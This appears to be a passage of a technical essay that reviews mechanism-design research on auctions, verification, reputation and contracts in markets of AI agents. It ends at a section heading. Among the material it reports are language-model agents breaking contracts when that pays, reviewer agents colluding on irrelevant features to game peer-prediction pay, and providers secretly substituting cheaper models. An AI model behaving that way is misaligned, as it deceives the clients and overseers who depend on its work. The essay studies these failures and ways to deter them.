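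Lovén and colleagues prove that no mechanism with one round of sealed bids can always prevent such lies while also maximising revenue and making honest bidding the best strategy. Their theorem covers agents whose private information is a single number, such as a value per unit. The proof has three main steps:

1. Maximising revenue with honest bids leaves essentially one mechanism. It ranks agents by their bids, adjusted for the values the operator expects from each, and gives each agent in turn as much as the remaining capacity allows.
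2. Honest bidding also determines the payments. An agent that bids b pays b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz, where x(z) is the amount it would receive if it bid z. In the example, agent 1 would receive 1 unit for bids up to 5 and 2 units above that, so it pays 10 × 2 − (5 × 1 + 5 × 2) = 5.
3. If the operator raises the next agent's bid slightly, the first agent would need a higher bid to keep its priority. Its allocation doesn't change, but its payment rises. When both agents' values follow the same distribution, the payment rises by the contested capacity times the increase in the bid, or 1 × 1 in the example.

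The theorem's definition of credibility is stricter than Akbarpour and Li's because it rules out any lie that is profitable for even one set of bids, including one that isn't profitable on average. This makes little difference here, since the same lie also raises the operator's expected revenue. The example shows that a similar lie works under VCG, so an operator that promises to maximise welfare instead of revenue isn't credible either.

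The theorem also requires that agents' possible values overlap enough for them to compete. Suppose agent 1's value is always between 10 and 11 per unit, and agent 2's is between 1 and 2. The mechanism that maximises revenue then always sells agent 1 its 2 units for a total of 20 and agent 2 its single unit for 1. These prices never vary, so the agents would notice any overcharge.

Lovén and colleagues simulated markets with 135 agents on one network and 68 on another. When capacity was scarce, raising existing bids earned the operator only about 0.003% to 0.02% of the market's total value. With so many agents, bids were close together, so the operator could not raise one much without changing the allocation. Inventing a bidder earned about 0.9% to 2.2%. The best invented bid was just below the lowest winning bid, so it lost but raised the price for every winner competing for the same capacity.

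Neither lie reduced the total value in these simulations, but the agents kept bidding honestly. The results therefore measure how much the operator can take from trusting agents, not how much value the market would lose if agents became suspicious.

### Public records and neutral operators

An operator can avoid the trilemma by holding an ascending auction in public. In the version that Lovén and colleagues use, each agent secures a unit once the remaining competitors cannot use it. In the server example, each agent secures one unit at a price of 0, because the other agent can use only 2 of the 3 units. When agent 2 leaves at a price of 5, agent 1 secures its second unit for 5. The payments are the same as under VCG.

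To charge agent 1 more, the operator would have to claim that agent 2 was still bidding, which it can't do because agent 2 announces its exit to everyone. The operator also publishes the prices and evidence of the server's capacity, so each agent can recompute what it should receive and pay. Honest bidding is therefore safe only because somebody can check how the operator runs the auction. A public record is enough for this check, without a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, as long as signatures show who sent each message and some technical method authenticates the capacity figures.

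The participants must also agree on a list of eligible bidders before the auction starts. In the simulations, the agents' checks rejected every altered record. When Lovén and colleagues removed the check against the list, an invented bidder passed the remaining checks in all 1,200 rounds. Checking the list would not reveal that the operator secretly controls a registered bidder.

Another solution is to remove the operator's reason to cheat. Agents pay the equipment owners directly, and the operator receives a fixed fee for each unit delivered. The operator must not own any of the equipment or have ties to any bidder. If demand also exceeds capacity, overcharging an agent earns the operator nothing, and VCG becomes credible. But if the operator receives any share of the payments, it has a reason to overcharge again. With a 10% commission, for example, an overcharge of 1 earns the operator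 0.1.

This solution replaces verification of the auction with an incentive for the operator, but somebody still has to confirm who owns the equipment, where the money goes and whether the units arrived.

A supplier can cheat even when the operator is honest. Suppose a supplier has three identical servers with no running costs, and three agents each want one server, which they value at 10, 8 and 6. If the supplier offers all three, no agent displaces another, so the VCG prices are zero. If it claims to have only two, the top two agents each pay 6. If the supplier keeps these payments, it earns 12 by withholding a server, and the market loses the 6 that the third agent would have gained.

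A public record doesn't reveal this lie, because the operator runs the auction correctly with the capacity the supplier reported. Paying suppliers directly can make the problem worse. For suppliers whose costs are known, Lovén and colleagues propose a payment that covers the supplier's cost and adds the smallest surplus that any capacity between the reported amount and a known maximum would have produced. If the maximum here is three servers, that surplus is zero whether the supplier offers two or three, so the supplier gains nothing by withholding one.

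### Sealed bids that the operator can't change

An ascending auction can take many rounds, which is impractical when an advertising exchange has to choose a winner in milliseconds. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes an auction that needs only two. In the first round, every bidder sends a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, and the operator forwards all the commitments to everyone. In the second, the bidders open their commitments and the operator forwards the bids.

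The operator can still create fake bidders, but it has to choose their bids before it sees the real ones. In the auction with bids of 10 and 6, it could commit to a fake bid of 9 and raise the price to 9. But if the highest real bid were 8, the fake bid would win and the operator would sell nothing.

Commitments alone are not enough, because the operator can refuse to open a fake bid that turns out to be too high. Ferreira and Weinberg give an example with one real buyer, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The best honest auction earns an average of 1. A dishonest operator commits to a fake bid of 2 and waits for the buyer's bid:

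- If the buyer bids 2, the operator opens the fake bid and charges 2.
- If the buyer bids 1, the operator leaves the fake bid closed and charges 1.

This earns the operator an average of 1.5. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine every bidder who doesn't open its commitment and give the money to the winner. With a fine of 1, the operator earns 2 in the first case and nothing in the second, so its average is 1 again and it no longer gains from the fake bid. The winner knows how much it is owed because it can see which of the commitments it received were never opened. As in the market for inference, the check works only with a penalty.

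The necessary fine depends on how much bidders' values vary. For distributions without heavy tails, such as the uniform and exponential distributions, a fine equal to the best minimum price is enough. For somewhat heavier tails, a larger fine can make the gain from cheating as small as the designer likes.

No fine deters cheating when buyers' values follow some very heavy-tailed distributions. Suppose the probability that a buyer's value exceeds x is 1/x, for any x above 1. An honest auction earns 1 on average. The operator could instead commit to ten enormous fake bids, spaced far apart. If the buyer outbids any of them, the operator opens only the fake bids below the buyer's. Otherwise, it opens them all and pays no fine. The operator rarely makes a sale, but those sales bring in so much that it earns at least 9.8 on average, after fines.

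Real buyers have limited budgets, and a fine above the largest possible value always deters the operator from leaving fake bids unrevealed. But an honest bidder that loses its connection between the two rounds pays the same fine, so a very large one could drive bidders away.

The method assumes a secure commitment scheme. A commitment must reveal nothing about the bid, and it must not let anyone with realistic computing power open it to a different amount. The scheme should also prevent the operator from turning one sealed bid into another, for example by adding 2 to it without knowing the amount. Ferreira and Weinberg mention a known scheme that should meet these requirements if a standard mathematical problem, the discrete logarithm, is hard to solve.

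### Proofs about secret rules

Bidders can usually check an auction's result only if they know its rules, but the rules may reveal a trade secret, such as the seller's cost. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A seller with cost c earns the most on average by charging (10 + c)/2, so a buyer who sees a price of 7 can work out that the cost is 4.

The seller could give the price to a trusted intermediary, but intermediaries can fail. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, recount how Goethe entrusted his lawyer with a secret minimum price for the rights to a poem, and the lawyer leaked it to the publisher. They replace the intermediary with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

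1. The seller commits to a hidden mechanism and proves that honest reporting is each buyer's best strategy and that no buyer loses by taking part.
2. The buyers report their values.
3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that the hidden mechanism produces it from these reports.

If the hidden rule is a price of 7 and the buyer reports 6, the buyer learns only that the price is higher than 6. The seller can't raise the price after seeing the report, because the proof would fail.

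The guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as is widely accepted, and that neither side has extraordinary computing power. They also allow a tiny probability of failure. Canetti and colleagues say that honest participants need essentially no more computing power than in an ordinary mechanism. That makes these proofs far more practical than proofs of model inference, probably because a pricing rule is much simpler than a neural network.

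However, the proofs don't show that every bid comes from a real bidder. If the operator sees a bid of 10 and can still enter a bid of 9 under a false name, it can correctly prove that a second-price auction gives a price of 9. Buyers also learn only the properties that the operator chooses to prove, and a mechanism that is safe for honest bidders can still give the item to the wrong bidder.

An operator with nothing to hide can publish rules that bidders can check for themselves. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) studies such rules for the same facility problem as Ferraioli and Ventre. It represents each mechanism as a decision tree that compares the residents' reported locations. For each resident and each pair of outcomes, a computer can quickly check whether a false report could move the facility closer to that resident.

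Checking the rules takes longer as the tree grows, and rules that are easy to check can produce worse outcomes. The median rule is the best one, but its tree becomes too large when there are many residents. With trees of manageable size and no random choices, the total distance for n residents can be of order n/log n times the minimum. A mechanism that may make random choices can get as close to the minimum as the designer likes. This check covers only the published rules, so residents still need another way to confirm that the operator followed them.

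| Method | What it assumes | Cheating it prevents or makes unprofitable | Cheating that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending auction with private messages | Independent values and the best minimum price | Fake bids above the minimum price | A group of bidders can still coordinate their bids |
| Public ascending auction | Reliable messages, a fixed list of bidders and authenticated capacity figures | False prices, altered bids and unlisted bidders | The operator secretly controls a listed bidder, or a supplier withholds capacity |
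| Neutral operator | Direct payments, no stake in the equipment, no ties to bidders and scarce capacity | Overcharging by the operator | A supplier withholds capacity |
| Committed bids with fines | A secure commitment scheme, collectable fines and no very heavy tails | Changing bids, or opening only the useful fake ones | Fake bidders can still take part, but don't raise expected revenue |
| Hidden mechanism with proofs | Hard mathematical problems and limited computing power | Changing the rules or announcing a wrong outcome | The operator enters bids under false names |

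## Games in which one safeguard is enough

Paying an auction operator a fixed fee replaced a check with an incentive. Several other games also seem to need only one of the two safeguards. They don't contradict a worst-case theorem, which needs only one market where both matter, but they are counterexamples to Guo's rule that multi-agent systems in general should have both. It is less clear whether these games really lack the other safeguard.

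### Programs that read each other

Two programmers share a computer, and each submits a program that decides whether the other may use her spare disk space. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B shares | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A refuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets a higher payoff by refusing, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both refuse. Their payoffs then add up to 2, instead of the 6 they would have had if neither refused.

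*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets each program read the other's text before it decides. Suppose both programmers submit the instruction "if the other program's text is identical to mine, share; otherwise, refuse". Both programs share, and each programmer gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program refuses and A gets at most 1. Neither programmer can gain by switching, even though nobody pays or fines them. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

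The method works for any finite game with any number of players. Each program checks the others' texts, and if one player's text differs, the rest play whatever holds that player's payoff down the most. A player's threat point is the payoff it can still secure in that case, which is 1 in the example. Tennenholtz proves that players can reach a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium exactly when independent choices can produce it and nobody gets less than their threat point.

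Program equilibrium makes good outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them. Both programs refusing is still an equilibrium, and so is A always sharing while B shares half the time, which gives A 1.5 and B 4.

Exact matching is also fragile. If one programmer writes the instruction in C++ and the other in Python, their programs fail to cooperate, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. An extra space could have the same effect.

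One remedy is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Two such programs can cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If a short enough proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that a proof system that can prove this conditional statement can also prove that both cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the argument to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

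However, proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). A program can instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what the opponent does against it. When two copies play each other, each simulates the other, and the simulated copies do the same, until one cooperates without running a simulation. With ε = 0.05, this takes 19 nested simulations on average. An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the program cooperates and 1 when it copies the defection, for an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

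With three players, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a random sequence that each program uses to determine how many layers of simulation remain. If all the programs share the sequence, they can reach any outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem that gives every player more than its threat point. Without shared randomness, simulation can't reach all of these outcomes.

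### How much the programs have to see

All these programs need enough information about their opponents to react to a change. Suppose instead that each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if players don't choose their programs at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game, so in the disk example both refuse again.

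In tests of intermediate cases, each of eight programs received a signal about its opponent. Transparency was the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. In one test, the programs cooperated only if they assigned a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent they would cooperate with. At a transparency of 47%, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that cooperated only when the probability was 100% needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic.

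Computation substitution is a hidden change of this kind. If a provider can show the client one program and run another, the client can't learn which program ran by reading the one it was shown. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by having a shared computer run the submitted programs. For model inference, the client would need a proof or trusted hardware to be equally sure that the provider ran the program it showed.

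Program equilibrium therefore contains a strong form of verification. Whether it also contains an incentive mechanism depends on how broadly we use the term. No designer sets payments, and the payoffs are the same as before, so in the narrow sense verification alone removes the whole loss of 4. But if the programs could read each other and still had to share or refuse unconditionally, both would refuse. B's program deters A from refusing by refusing in return, which cuts A's payoff from 5 to 1, just as a fine of 4 would.

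*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes program equilibrium as a form of conditional commitment, like a legal contract that each party honours only if the other does. That seems the better description, because the players have written the incentives into their programs.

The game also leaves out hidden information, because both programmers know all the payoffs. A client choosing between two language models would still have to find out which is better at the job, and reading their code would hardly help.

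### Ruling out lies instead of charging for them

Verification can also replace payments when agents have private information about how much they value something. Suppose an operator gives a free hour on a graphics chip to the agent that reports the highest value for it. Agent A values the hour at 10 and agent B at 6. B can claim 11 and win, which wastes 4 in value. A second-price auction would prevent this by charging B 10. The operator could also prevent it by checking that no agent overstates its value, since understating never helps an agent win.

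*Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) examines which lies a designer has to rule out in general. It starts with an allocation rule that suitable payments would make truthful, then removes the payments. Let θ be an agent's true values, θ′ a false report, and f(θ) what the agent receives after reporting θ. The lie is harmless if the agent likes f(θ) at least as much as f(θ′). The designer has to detect or prevent only the remaining lies.

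The necessary check is sometimes practical to carry out. Ceppi and colleagues cite a model in which a government allocates licences to sell goods in various cities. Companies might overstate how much a licence is worth to them, but the government can check whether the winner has enough goods in stock. If each company wants one particular set of cities, preventing overstatement makes payments unnecessary.

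Preventing overstatement is not enough when an agent would accept either of two items. Suppose A values a small chip at 5 and a large one at 8, and B can use only the large one, which it values at 4. The best allocation gives A the small chip and B the large one, for a total of 9. But A prefers the large chip if both are free. If A reports a value of only 3 for the small chip, the best allocation appears to be worth 3 + 4 = 7, so giving A the large chip, for a value of 8, appears better. A then gets the large chip without overstating any value, and the total falls from 9 to 8.

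Ceppi and colleagues suggest a stronger check for this case: the agent must report its value for its favourite correctly and must not overstate the other. But A's lie passes this check too, since A correctly reports 8 for the large chip and understates the small one. By the geometric condition they derive earlier in the paper, the operator has to check two things:

- A doesn't overstate its value for either chip.
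- A doesn't overstate how much more the large chip is worth to it than the small one. The true difference is 3, and the lie makes it 5.

Rules that hand out lotteries are harder to protect from lies. If one check must work for every such rule, the only harmless lies, apart from special cases, are those that shrink all of an agent's values by the same factor. A could harmlessly report 2.5 and 4 for the two chips, but reporting 2.5 and 3.9 would be profitable under some rule.

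### Finding the smallest set of lies

For a single known rule, the smallest set is unique and easy to define, since it contains every profitable lie and no others. Finding it by brute force can take a long time, because a lie belongs in the set if it is profitable against even one combination of the other agents' reports. If each agent has 10 possible types, it has 90 possible lies. With five agents, a computer has to test each lie against 10,000 combinations. With 20 agents, there are 10¹⁹ combinations.

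Ceppi and colleagues reduce this work by looking for lies that are harmless under every deterministic rule that payments could make truthful. The designer then only has to compare pairs of things an agent could receive. If an agent could receive either of the two chips or nothing, there are three pairs. This check may be stricter than a particular rule requires. They give no general result on how hard it is to find the smallest set for a given rule.

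A designer often can't choose which lies to detect and has to find the best rule for the checks that are available. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding that rule is NP-hard in general, even if there are only two outcomes and all agents have the same preferences.

The difficulty arises because the best rule may rely on agents lying. Suppose agents run small, medium or large models, and each can pass for one size larger than it is. A client wants to hire only the medium and large agents. If it accepts agents that claim to be medium, the small ones will claim that too. If it accepts only agents that claim to be large, the medium ones will lie and get the job, while the small ones can't pass for large. No rule under which every agent is honest can select all the medium and large agents and exclude the small ones.

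Partial verification needs no payments, and in the chip example it reaches the same allocation as VCG, whereas scheduling without payments still lost some value. But it may still rely on incentives, because Ceppi and colleagues allow the designer to deter lies with penalties, such as excluding an agent from the market. Even if the designer makes those lies impossible, the allocation rule must make the remaining lies harmless. If an operator gave the chip to the agent with the lowest reported value, preventing overstatement would achieve nothing, because agents would understate their values instead.

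### Paying reviewers by comparing their reports

Incentives can also work when nobody can check a report against the truth. Suppose a client buys contract summaries it can't judge and hires two agents to review them. 90% of the summaries are good, and each reviewer independently judges a summary correctly 80% of the time.

If the client pays a reviewer whenever its verdict matches the other reviewer's, a reviewer that thinks a summary is bad earns more by calling it good. Most summaries are good, so it should still expect a chance of about 62% that the other reviewer will call this one good.

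A method called peer prediction corrects for this. From a reviewer's report, the client calculates the probability p that the other reviewer will say "good". It then pays the reviewer 1 − (1 − p)² if the other does say "good", and 1 − p² if not. This is a quadratic scoring rule, and an agent's expected pay under it is highest when p is the probability the agent actually believes. Here, p is 0.784 after a report of "good" and 0.615 after a report of "bad". If the other reviewer is honest, the expected payments are:

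| What the reviewer thinks | Pay for reporting "good" | Pay for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is good | 0.831 | 0.802 |
| The summary is bad | 0.735 | 0.763 |

Honesty pays more in both rows, but the margins are small. A reviewer that says "good" without reading anything expects a payment of 0.806, compared with 0.813 for one that reads and reports honestly. If reading a summary costs 0.05, the client has to multiply the payments by about seven to make reading worthwhile. The client can subtract a fixed amount from every payment to keep the total affordable.

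The method assumes that the reviewers' judgements are correlated, so that what one reviewer sees changes what it expects the other to say. If both were only guessing, p would be the same after either judgement, and neither reviewer would have a reason to be honest. The client must also know the probabilities well enough to calculate p.

A harder problem is that honesty is not the only equilibrium. If both reviewers always say "good" without reading, the client learns nothing, but each reviewer earns 0.953, more than honest reviewers earn. Neither would gain by changing its report.

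The client can remove this advantage by paying reviewers their rate of agreement on the same summary minus their rate of agreement on different summaries. Honest reviewers agree 68% of the time on the same summary and 61.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.065 on average. Reviewers that always say "good" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing.

But reviewers can still coordinate on something irrelevant, such as length. If half the summaries are long and both reviewers call only those good, their ratings always match on the same summary but match only half the time on two different summaries. Each reviewer earns 0.5, far more than an honest reviewer would. Two agents running the same language model could do this without planning to, and their shared mistakes would also count as agreement.

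Peer prediction works with payments alone if verification means comparing a report with the truth, which the client never does. In a broader sense, it also relies on verification, because an independent second opinion is evidence of whether a report was true. If the second reviewer stops reading, the first has no reason to keep reading either.

That evidence can also help deter bad work by the provider. In the two-provider market, a gap of 5 between pay for success and pay for failure was enough to deter cutting corners. If pay instead depends on a reviewer that is right 80% of the time, the gap has to be at least 8⅓, because cutting corners lowers the chance of success by 0.2 but the chance of a good review by only 0.12.

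### Future business in place of proofs

A client that discovers bad work can also take its next job elsewhere. Oesterheld compares his simulation program with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In a repeated market, the client reacts to what the provider actually did, so it doesn't have to read or simulate the provider's program.

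Suppose a provider earns a profit π on each job it does properly and can gain an extra s by substituting a cheaper model. Let δ be today's value of one unit of profit in the next round, including the risk that there is no next round. If the client sees the substitution after the round and never returns, the provider compares two amounts:

1. Substituting gains it s now.
2. Staying honest keeps its future profits, which are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ).

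So it does best to stay honest if

δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ s.

In the market for inference, the payment was 1, the cost of running the promised model 0.5 and the saving 0.2. The profit is 0.5, so any δ above about 0.29 is enough. If competition reduces the profit to 0.02, however, δ has to be at least 0.91. A provider that makes no profit has nothing to lose, so a client that relies on reputation must pay more than the job costs, and this premium is part of the incentive.

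The client also has to notice the substitution. If it notices with probability d after each round, the condition becomes

d × δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ s.

With a profit of 0.5 and a saving of 0.2, the client has to notice at least this share of substitutions:

| δ | Value of future business | Share the client must notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 0.4% |

The condition has the same form as the one for audits and fines, with lost business in place of the withheld payment and the fine. In a long relationship, even rare or late discoveries are enough to deter the provider, but if d is zero, no amount of future business will.

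Clients may have to judge a provider by its failed jobs alone. Suppose honest work succeeds 90% of the time, δ is 0.9, and the client leaves after the first failure. An honest provider's business with the client is worth about 2.6. If substitution lowers the success rate to 70%, a provider that always substitutes expects about 1.9, so it prefers to be honest. If the success rate falls only to 85%, always substituting is worth about 3.0, so the provider cheats. The client also leaves an honest provider after ten jobs on average, which is wasteful if the next provider is worse.

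Reputation fails too if a provider can change its name. If δ is 0.9 and the provider can return under a new name after missing one job, it loses 0.45 instead of 4.5, so clients have to notice at least 44% of substitutions to deter them. Reputation also fails if everyone knows which job is the last, because the provider will cheat on that one. A client that expects this has no reason to reward honesty on the job before it, and the same reasoning extends back to the first job.

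### Guo's open problem on reputation

In Open Problem 5.1, Guo asks whether reputation could replace cryptographic verification in a repeated market, or whether it would only lower ρ, the fraction of assignments on which agents substitute. Guo's bound on the loss without verification shrinks in proportion to ρ.

If the condition above holds for every provider, there is an equilibrium in which none of them substitutes. In that equilibrium, ρ is zero and the loss disappears, even without proofs. If the condition fails for some providers, reputation only lowers ρ. For example, if a fifth of the providers plan to leave the market after this round and the rest value their future business, ρ is about 0.2 and the loss still grows with the number of tasks.

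Neither answer holds if clients never learn anything about the work. Guo's theorem assumes that a client without verification can't detect substitution, so d is zero even if the market repeats forever. Reputation can therefore replace cryptographic verification, but clients still need some weaker way of noticing bad work, such as an occasional audit, a failed result or another client's complaint.

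By the broad definition, such a market does use verification, because the client's experience is a check on the outcome. One could also reasonably say that it has none, since nobody inspects the computation and the client learns enough from ordinary experience. Either way, a client that has to notice only 4.4% of substitutions can use methods that take far fewer resources than those needed to be certain about every answer.

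Guo also asks whether the bound for both safeguards keeps its form when welfare accounts for fairness. It probably does for a measure that counts only the worst-off client. If each client's result is worth between 0 and V_max, an error can lower this measure by at most V_max, and the probabilities of the two kinds of error still add up as before. But this assumes that the mechanism finds the fairest assignment when everyone is honest. The scheduling results suggest this could be difficult, because the makespan also depends only on the machine that finishes last, and payments alone could not minimise it.

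Prompts can also drift while the market is running. Guo's limit on preference reversals assumes that prompts shift an agent's valuation by a similar amount at each decision. If each decision instead adds a new, independent shift to the earlier ones, the variance grows, and over ten decisions the limit rises from 0.025 to about 0.14. This is nearly as large as the rate of reasoning errors that Guo measured for GPT-4.

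## Losses that remain when contracts are incomplete or agents are misaligned

Reputation and peer review can sometimes replace a missing safeguard. But a market with both incentive mechanisms and verification can still lose value if its rules leave out something that matters or if an agent pursues a goal that its owner doesn't share. Guo's theorem doesn't rule out such losses.

### Contracts that can't tell situations apart

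*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies incomplete rules. In its model, a state describes the circumstances that the agents face, and a mechanism can respond only to the group of states, or cell, that contains the actual state.

Suppose two agents run a website, and their contract specifies what to do when traffic surges. Both should add servers if the surge comes from customers, but block traffic if it comes from an attack. If nobody can prove which it is, the two states belong to the same cell, and one rule has to cover both. Huang and colleagues call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its states.

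An incontractible cell doesn't have to cause a loss. If both agents can recognise an attack and both profit from blocking it, they will block it without a contract. The theorem therefore needs the stronger assumption that, under every mechanism available to the designer, there is a positive probability of a state in which the best outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because some agent would gain by changing its own action.

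The expected loss under a mechanism M is

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W_M(ω)],

where W*(ω) is the highest total payoff possible in state ω, and W_M(ω) is the total payoff in the best equilibrium under M. The theorem states that Δ(M) is positive for every available mechanism. The proof is short:

1. Take a state in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium.
2. Self-interested agents end up in some equilibrium, and even the best one is worth less than W*.
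3. Such states have positive probability, and the loss is never negative in any other state, so the average loss is positive.

Huang and colleagues also show that the loss is at least p_min × γ, where p_min is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest amount by which any other outcome falls short of the best one. If p_min is 0.001 and γ is 10, for example, this minimum is only 0.01.

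The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that self-interested agents can't sustain the best outcome. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. In their May 2026 version, they claim that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, while the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, uses "common" instead. Neither word has a formal definition, so the theorem's importance depends on how often its assumption holds.

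### A contract that can't see effort

One set of experiments uses hidden effort to make contracts incomplete. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and to put in high or low effort. A contract's terms can depend on defection but not on effort.

The table uses Huang and colleagues' payoff formulas, with convenient numbers, to show a prisoner's dilemma after a contract has forced both agents to cooperate. A's payoff comes first.

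| | B: high effort | B: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| A: high effort | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| A: low effort | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

Without a contract, both agents defect and their payoffs add up to 8. With the contract, the best equilibrium has one agent working hard and the other slacking, for a total of 31. The best possible total, 32, can't be reached in equilibrium because either agent could slack and get 18 instead of 16.

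A loss remains, consistent with the theorem, but the contract reduces it from 24 to 1. The formulas give this ratio for every prisoner's dilemma in the experiments. Real agents could do worse than the best equilibrium because they have to agree on who gets to slack. If both slack, the total is 24.

Huang and colleagues propose prosocial agents, each of which maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff. When both agents work hard, A would gain 2 by slacking but lower the total by 1, so A keeps working hard if λ is at least 2. This threshold is the same for all their prisoner's dilemmas. In the example, cooperating with high effort is each agent's best choice for any λ above 2, whatever the other agent does and even without a contract.

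More generally, they prove that a large enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium if agents know enough to identify it and don't prefer another outcome with the same total. Prosocial agents can therefore use information that they can't prove to anyone. But good intentions won't help agents that can't tell an attack from a rush of customers.

### What the experiments measured

Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 one-shot games with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. The agents played with no contract, with an unenforced agreement in ordinary language, or with an agreement enforced by a computer program. The table shows how often they reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, averaged over the five models.

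| | Selfish prompt | Neither prompt | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced contract | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Huang and colleagues report a gap of about 60 percentage points between selfish and prosocial agents even when contracts are enforced. The gap was 68 points in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits an agent only if the other agent cooperates too. In games without the effort choice, both gaps fell to 16 points and were no longer statistically significant.

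These gaps are based on how many games missed the best outcome, so a game with a total payoff of 31 out of a possible 32 counts as a complete failure. The difference in payoffs was smaller. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt.

The results in the middle column also weaken the case against contracts. Agents with neither prompt reached the best outcome in almost nine in ten games once they had a contract, even an unenforced one that couldn't mention effort. The large gap appears mainly when the prompt tells agents to be selfish.

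In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents broke contracts when doing so benefited them and left out contingencies they could have included. Forbidding violations or having agents deal with each other repeatedly made violations less common, but often substantially reduced value.

Huang and colleagues also had five agents fish from a shared pond for up to 12 months. The pond held at most 100 fish, and the stock doubled each month, so the agents could take 50 fish a month indefinitely. Across all contract settings and both versions of the pond, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 fish. When the growth rate was fixed, unenforced contracts raised the total catch by about 32 fish, but enforced contracts lowered it by about 28.

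A good contract for the pond with fixed growth is easy to write, since it only needs to limit each agent to 10 fish a month. The agents instead set limits that were too low, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which an inefficient contract was in force. This loss came from bad drafting rather than from a limit on what the contract could express.

In the other version, the growth rate varied at random. Huang and colleagues treat this as something a contract can't cover, but a contract could base each month's limit on the number of fish in the pond, which can be easy to verify afterward even if no one could have predicted it.

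### How much better verification would remove

If low effort could be detected in the effort example, any fine above 2 would make slacking unprofitable and eliminate the remaining loss. Huang and colleagues prove a lemma about the opposite case: if a profitable defection leaves the same verifiable record as the best outcome, no mechanism that relies on that record can deter it.

Another lemma in the paper describes a loss that better verification can't remove. If the designer sees everything but can't collect a fine above 1.5, an agent that slacks still gains 0.5, so the remedy is a larger penalty.

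Huang and colleagues list five reasons from economics why contracts are incomplete, and better checks would help with only some of them:

| Why the contract is incomplete | Would better verification help? |
|---|---|
| The parties can observe a fact but can't prove it | Yes, if it produces evidence that the mechanism can use |
| Rare events aren't worth the cost of drafting a clause | Not unless it also makes drafting cheaper |
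| The situation is too complex to describe | Not by itself |
| The parties deliberately keep terms vague | No, because they could already verify the facts |
| Enforcement costs too much | Yes if checking is the expensive part, but not if collecting the penalty is |

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties can write a contract in terms of payoffs, without describing physical events, if they can forecast the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Other economists dispute whether these conditions are realistic.

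*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether an option contract can protect a seller's investment in adapting a product to a buyer's needs. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can demand a lower price, so the seller may decide not to invest. An option that excluded renegotiation protected the investment in every game where its price was above both the production cost and the value of the unadapted product, but below the value of the adapted one. At that price, buying is worthwhile only if the product has been adapted, so the contract doesn't have to define or verify adaptation. An option that allowed renegotiation did not protect the investment. The result comes from a simple one-shot game, and the parties must be able to commit to not renegotiating.

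*CoopEval* (2026) notes that some contracts leave only equilibria with the highest total welfare, although they may divide it unequally. These contracts make a player share its gains when another player cooperates, so someone must be able to tell who cooperated.

### Who checks that an agent is prosocial?

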